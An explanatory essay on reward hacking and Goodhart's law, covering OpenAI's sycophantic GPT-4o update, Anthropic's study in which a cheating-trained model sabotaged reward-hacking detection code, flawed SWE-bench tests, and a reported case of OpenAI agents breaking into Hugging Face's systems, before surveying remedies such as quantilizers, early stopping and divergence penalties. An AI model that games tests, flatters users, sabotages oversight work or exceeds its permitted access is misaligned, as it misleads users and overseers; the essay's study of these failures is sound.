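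OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal looked useful because a thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong. The other changes in the update also looked useful when OpenAI tested each one separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

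Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to go by the evaluation and trial results. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor check for this fault because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it.

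This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to confirm it. But it is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI was admitting a mistake and had seen the reward signals.

### Cheating in training and in tests

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problem.

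As the cheating became common, the model also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model continued to cheat. The study shows that this effect can happen but does not measure how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the vulnerable tasks.

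The tests can be faulty even when no model cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that companies long used to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about one in six of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score well below 100%, and could raise its score only by guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required.

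Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

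### Acemoglu's argument about distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026) that the trouble with the most advanced AI systems comes from how they are trained, not from their being too intelligent to control. He says developers train them relentlessly on narrow measures, such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task.

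Acemoglu suggests that this happens because developers want one general model to do legal work, programming and advanced mathematics, so they adjust the whole model again for each new kind of task. Each round adds a skill, but it may also fit the model too closely to that task's measure and distort its behaviour elsewhere. He compares the result to a car with an excellent engine and unreliable steering. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and applications built for one field, with measures carefully chosen for it. If a model does only legal work, he reasons, a fault in its legal training should not cause trouble in other fields.

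There is good evidence for the first part of this argument, and OpenAI's own explanation of the GPT-4o update fits it closely. The mechanism is much less certain. Acemoglu himself calls it a suspicion and says nobody can know for sure with models this complex. Anthropic's experiment supports his view to some extent, because training on programming tasks changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. But changing the instructions prevented most of the damage, with the same general model and the same faulty tests, so retraining one model for many tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

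Gans also offers some theoretical support. If developers combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into one reward with fixed weights and train a chatbot hard on it, the chatbot will concentrate on the answers that are best by those weights. It may then be worse than it needs to be for anyone who weighs the criteria differently, which Gans calls a capability tax. His remedy is quite different from Acemoglu's. He would keep a broadly capable model, where practical, and apply each user's priorities when selecting among its answers.

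Acemoglu's call for simpler measures is the weakest part of his case, because a simple measure usually leaves more out. Sahoo and Shenk's reward was about as simple as a reward can be, and their model worked only on legal questions, yet training ruined it for legal work. Confining a model to one field may keep the damage from spreading, but it doesn't improve the measure used there.

### Real gains and exact checks

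Training on proxies has also made these systems far more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. People's preferences are close to what the training rewarded, so this comparison could miss faults that raters don't notice. Still, the original GPT-3 often failed to follow plain instructions, and the improvement is obvious. Gao and colleagues' curves also rise before they fall, so a developer who stops near the peak has a better chatbot than the one they started with.

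In some fields, developers can replace the reward model with an exact check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. This leaves no learned reward model to exploit, which is the reason the Chinese company DeepSeek gave in January 2025 for not using one to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model. With rewards mainly for correct answers, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. The competition's questions were already public, but if the model had seen them before this training, that could have helped its earlier score too, so memory is unlikely to explain the gain.

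A smaller study, *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), left a model unchanged and used an exact check of success to improve its written instructions for simulated household tasks. The best instructions gave sensible advice, such as not repeating an action that had just failed, and raised success on new tasks from 64% to 76%. The study did not compare the exact check with a learned reward, and rewriting instructions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, so this is only slight evidence that exact checks are safer.

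An exact check can still miss part of the goal. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound argument. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve this, because the judge has its own blind spots that training can exploit. In Anthropic's study, the model learned to get round the automatic tests for its programming tasks. The researchers wanted working code, but the tests measured whether the program reported success.

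Exact checks work best for formal proofs, which a computer can verify line by line. If someone has stated the theorem correctly, a valid proof is all a mathematician wants from the task. Very few requests to chatbots can be checked this way. No program can verify that a chatbot has given someone good advice about a divorce, for example, so for most conversations developers still depend on ratings from people, or from models trained to imitate them.

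## Ways of using a measure without maximising it

Simply maximising a measure is reasonable when an exact check covers the whole goal, as with formal proofs, or when the measure's errors are modest and nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Maier and colleagues add that it is also reasonable when the goal has a heavier-tailed distribution than the errors.

Maximising can still be the best choice when the goal is uncertain. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a blog post, describes a robot that can wait in either of two squares and does not know which one earns a reward. Suppose the left square has a 60% chance of being the right one, the robot has 100 turns, and each turn in the rewarded square is worth 1. Staying on the left is then worth 60 on average, while splitting the time equally is worth 50. No other plan has a higher expected value than staying on the left, although the robot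 may seem to have fixed on one guess.

With diminishing returns, it is better to split the turns. If t turns in the rewarded square are worth √t, staying on the left averages 6, while spending 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right averages 7.2. The post concludes that people who fear extreme results usually know something important about the goal that they have not managed to include in the measure. The remedies are mostly for these people.

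### Good enough, or a random choice from the best

In the 1950s the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon popularised the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing diner might decide that four stars is enough and choose the first restaurant with that rating. Simon was describing how people make decisions with limited time and information, but stopping the search early also puts less optimisation pressure on the measure.

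Limiting a machine's target does not necessarily limit its methods. A machine built to make only a million paperclips might still prevent anyone from switching it off, as the surest way to reach that number. It might also build a maximiser to do the job. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, discusses this second problem and introduces a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that restricts the methods too.

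Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in the same position, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by the measure and picks one at random from the top 1%, say, keeping their relative likelihoods. No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in 10,000 cases, the worst possibility is that every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, and the chance of disaster is then

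(1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100

If a disastrous action ranked first, a maximiser would take it every time. The table shows how the bound changes with the fraction, and gives the average score if scores are normally distributed.

| Choose from the top | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
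| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | certain |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the step before. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm has a higher expected score.

The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps in a row, each of which people take once in 100 cases. Ordinary behaviour then causes the disaster once in 10,000 cases, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at each step could take both steps every time. Choosing once among complete plans would restore the bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to calculate the result, although it assumes that the hidden harms of different decisions are independent.

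Someone also has to decide what counts as ordinary behaviour. If the distribution comes from a model that predicts what a person would do, a very accurate model may put nearly all the probability on one action, leaving no real choice. A less accurate model gives a wider choice, but the extra options reflect its mistakes as much as anything the person might do. And if the task is to cure a cancer that has no known cure, even the best 1% of ordinary actions will not include one that works. Choosing from the best billionth might produce a cure, but the bound would then offer no protection.

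Carey (2019) found, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, that the guarantee is useful only if there is also a limit to how much good the measure can overlook. Suppose a hospital ranks nurses' rounds by the number of patients seen. The count misses the considerable good done when some nurses stop to investigate a worrying symptom, which could offset the harm done on the most hurried rounds. Ordinary rounds are then safe on average, but the top 1% may include all the hurried ones and none of the careful ones. If the measure can overlook unlimited good but only limited harm, either imitating the ordinary rounds or plain maximising has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

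Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the ordinary behaviour. A program trained to maximise the measure exploited it in all three. In one, a hopping robot was scored by how far it leaned forward, so it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in every task, but pure imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of them. Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task.

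Quantilizers still rank actions by a utility function that may be wrong. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes designing agents with no utility function or other quantity to maximise.

### Stopping early

Another way to limit the pressure is to maximise the measure as usual but stop before the goal begins to suffer. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop. They used the geometry behind Skalse and colleagues' result, in which a reward function is a direction in the space of possible behaviour.

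A walker wants to get as far as possible in a direction 60° east of north, but is told to go as far north as possible. In open country, every 100 metres north takes them 50 metres in the direction they want. Then they reach a fence that runs from south-east to north-west. They can still get further north by following it north-west, but every 100 metres along the fence takes them 26 metres back from where they want to go. If the direction they wanted were only 30° east of north, the same 100 metres would take them 26 metres forward.

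In this picture, north is the proxy, and the fence is a limit on what the agent can do. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, so the goal also rises at first if the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90°. Training changes direction when it reaches a limit, and the goal may start to fall at each change.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. Along the fence, the walker gains northward distance at 71% of the rate in open country. With a bound of 60°, the threshold is 87%, so the walker should stop at the fence. With a bound of 30°, the threshold is 50%, so the walker should continue along it.

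Because the rule guards against the worst direction within the bound, it can lose reward when the true direction is a better one. If the walker's true direction had been 60° *west* of north, following the fence would have been almost ideal. In 30,400 cases from small artificial environments, such as grids, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In the roughly four-fifths of cases without a fall, stopping early could only reduce the true reward or make no difference.

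A commenter on a blog post about the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the geometric picture depends on drawing reward functions at random, since random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The experiments partly avoid this by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. But designers do not choose proxies at random, so the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. The rule also gives no protection if θ is set too low.

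Nobody can calculate these angles exactly for a system as large as a chatbot, so developers look for other warning signs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a chatbot. This gave better results than the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, but the results were judged by GPT-4, which may have blind spots of its own. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against waiting for the score to level off, because quality can start to fall while the score is still rising. It recommends using evidence of quality that the optimisation has no access to. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not provide such evidence.

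### Penalties for leaving the starting point

The usual penalty in chatbot training is based on KL divergence, which can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average of new frequency ÷ old frequency across everything the new policy does, minus 1. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and gains are in standard deviations, they prove that

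true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8, scores are normal, and the new policy picks at random from the top half of the old policy's choices. Each remaining option becomes twice as frequent, so χ² is 1. The proxy gain is 0.80 and the true gain is at least 0.25. If the new policy picks from the top 1% instead, χ² is 99, and the formula allows a loss of up to 4.1. A correlation of 0.8 therefore guarantees an improvement only when selection is gentle, though the actual result will often be much better than the guarantee.

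The χ² penalty also prevents the exploit that worked against the KL penalty, which was to give answers with enormous rewards slightly more often. In the earlier example, raising the threshold for those answers from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for leading to different situations from the original policy, not only for making different choices. They tested this on simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes similar choices to the original, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward for this task (in thousands) and for a chatbot, with higher being better.

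| Training | Insulin control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, new χ² penalty | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −43.4 | not tested |

For insulin, the new penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have. The chatbot result is weaker evidence, because the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs, and the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers also reported results for each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't see.

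A penalty of this kind preserves the starting policy's faults as well as its strengths, and it discourages anything the starting policy would rarely do. Developers can relax the penalty by moving the starting point during training. In theory, resetting the starting point k times should have the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resetting brought a similar proxy reward but a significantly higher true reward, so the path the policy takes during training seems to matter as well as how far it moves.

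Penalties also have to apply to the right quantity. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that limiting how many words an optimiser may change in a chatbot's instructions does not limit how much the chatbot's behaviour changes. Banning a known exploit can work better than any penalty.

### Floors, cautious scores and questions

Lower pressure does not fix an unreliable measure, so Wang and colleagues recommend combining limits on pressure with changes to the reward itself. The simplest change is to add minimum levels. Suppose the town with £12 million must spend at least £3 million on each of its three services. The software that valued a pound on schools 1% too highly previously put all the money into schools, and value fell without limit. It now spends £6 million on schools and £3 million on each of the other services, which gives a value of 3.99, compared with a maximum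 of 4.16. Value cannot fall below 3.30, whatever the software maximises.

That guarantee covers only the services on the list. If the town also needs road repairs but nobody set a minimum for them, the software may spend nothing on roads. *Correlated Proxies* similarly criticises constraints in general for moving the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

Using more measures helps less than people often expect, because adding them up with fixed weights produces a single measure again. The town's original proxy was already a sum of two terms. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing, so adding even a crude measure of art reduces the pressure to drop it. But adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on all of them. One can instead leave the measures unweighted,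 reject any option that another beats on every measure, and choose among the rest by judgement. A machine can't maximise such a list, because the list doesn't fully rank the options.

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose that three models give a good answer 0.62, 0.60 and 0.65, and a strange one 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70. The strange answer has the higher average but the lower minimum. Taking the minimum penalises answers that the models disagree on, and these answers are often unlike anything that people rated. It also penalises answers that are unusual because they are unusually good. If all the models learned from the same ratings that longer answers are better, they will all give a long, empty answer a high score, so its minimum will be high. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*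 (2026) cites two earlier papers on such ensembles, one of which says in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A machine that treats its measure as evidence about the goal can also ask for help. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a reward function as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind. For example, if the designer of a robot's reward function was thinking of grass and dirt, a good score for crossing lava is very little evidence that the robot should cross it, and a cautious robot should go round.

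A machine can gain a lot by asking about its goal. In the example of the two squares, suppose the robot can give up 5 of its 100 turns to find out which square earns the reward. It then gets 95 instead of an average of 60. But if it puts the probability of the left square at 99%, it expects 99 without asking, so it does not ask. A machine that is wrongly confident about its goal will therefore stop asking when it most needs to ask. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could show when more information is necessary, though they leave most of that work to others. Marklund and colleagues' result about catastrophe does not apply directly to a machine that keeps asking, because the machine's objective is not fixed in advance. However, people's answers are also a measure, and a capable machine might learn to ask questions in ways that produce favourable answers.

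### Audits, secrecy and judgement

When people respond to a measure, an institution can change how it uses the number as well as how it calculates it. One option is to add a second measurement with no rewards or penalties attached, like the national test that showed how much of the improvement in Texas pupils' scores was specific to the state's own test. Such an audit is fairly cheap because it needs only a sample of pupils. Officials can use it to judge how far to trust the main measure, but they cannot learn much from it about any one school. If they start to reward schools for doing well in the audit, it will become less reliable as a check and they will need another one.

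Those who set a measure can also keep it secret. People who understand the goal but not the measure have little choice but to work towards the goal. As Manheim notes, the measure becomes harder to keep secret as people see who gets rewarded, and the officials who keep the secret may have reasons to reveal it. Schools keep examination questions secret by writing new ones every year, though pupils who know what kinds of question to expect still have an advantage.

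A related method is to announce several measures and pick one at random at the end. In the earlier model of inflated scores, people at stakes of 4 spent an average of 8 each on inflation, and the correlation between score and ability fell to 0.45. Suppose instead that there are four tests, each with a one-in-four chance of counting, and that inflating one score doesn't help with the others. The stakes on each test are then effectively 1, the correlation is 0.89, and average spending on inflation falls to 2 each. Publishing the average of all four scores would have the same effect in this model, but someone would have to mark all four tests. Neither method helps if one trick, such as bribing the examiner, raises every score.

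Officials could also choose the weights after seeing the results and ignore any measure that people have obviously manipulated. Manheim warns that this looks unfair and gives the officials a chance to be corrupt themselves. He suggests leaving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved. Delay is another problem, since people can't learn from feedback that arrives at the end of the year.

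Human judgement can catch what a count misses. Programmers who review each other's work will notice code that someone wrote quickly and badly, which a count of finished tasks would reward. But people can win good reviews by flattery, and colleagues competing for a fixed number of bonuses have a reason to mark each other down. Reviews also take time away from the work.

One way to apply Simon's idea is to pay salespeople a bonus for reaching a set figure instead of rewarding every extra sale. Manheim suggests this would give them less reason to pester customers or take credit for colleagues' work. But thresholds have side effects, as when Chicago's teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's example of airline crews, whose working hours are limited by regulation. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the limit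 as they can, and some crews may work more than they did before it was introduced.

Manheim also advises designers to imagine, before they introduce a measure, how they would cheat on it, and to check regularly for cheating afterwards. He thinks the effort should depend on how much is at stake, and that sometimes it is best not to measure at all.

### Maximising as a rule of life

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, wrote that the movement is about maximising, which is dangerous for people who may be wrong about what is good. He added that its members mostly avoid the danger by being moderate in practice. Manheim disagreed with both claims. He pointed out that the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism has two parts,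 research into how to do the most good and the use of the findings to try to improve the world, and that only the research part mentions maximising.

Manheim thought that maximising had already done harm within effective altruism. Too many members were aiming for the same few careers, although even a movement concerned only with AI would need designers, historians and people to look after everyone's mental health. Some who might have become professors of computer science had instead taken well-paid jobs around 2014 to donate more. Others stayed away because they thought giving 1% of their income, or working on climate change, would not count. He would like effective altruism to be more like exercise or saving for retirement, which nearly everyone thinks worthwhile and few people try to maximise.

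Some readers replied that the best opportunities do far more good than excellent ones, so one project in the 99th percentile may be worth more than two in the 90th. They argued that only people who insist on the best are likely to find it. They also saw the crowding as bad maximising, since a group that was doing the most good would spread its members across different jobs. Manheim answered that the movement had already examined thousands of options, and that spending 1% of its donations on looking for better ones was obviously sensible, 10% was defensible, and half would be unreasonable.

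Much of this disagreement depends on how extreme the charities' effects, and the errors in estimating them, can be. If charities differ enormously and the estimates of their effects are fairly accurate, the charity with the highest estimate is probably outstanding, and a long search is worthwhile. If the estimates can be wrong by enormous amounts, the highest one may be mostly error. The first case fits health programmes with several large trials better than it fits attempts to influence the distant future.

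A committed maximiser can accept nearly everything in Manheim's argument. If maximising a proxy predictably does harm, someone who wants the best expected results will not maximise it. Utilitarians since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have distinguished the standard for judging whether an action is right from the method people should use to decide, and the best method may be a simple rule or a habit of moderation. Several of the technical remedies also maximise something. Karwowski and colleagues' rule picks the stopping point whose worst possible result is best, and a penalty changes the quantity that training maximises.

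This reply seems right about what justifies caution, but it gives little help in deciding how much caution to use. To work that out from expected results, people need to know how likely their measure is to fail and how badly, and they usually know least about that at the extremes. Neth suggests in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the harm from maximising a proxy utility function is a problem for applying decision theory at all, since the utilities people can write down are nearly always proxies.

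People who are maximising the same measure can also have reason to act differently. A donor with £1,000 is like the robot whose turns are all worth the same, because so small a gift hardly changes how much good the next pound would do. They should give everything to the charity that looks best after allowing for errors in the estimates. A foundation with billions faces diminishing returns and should spread its money, even if it has the same goal and estimates.
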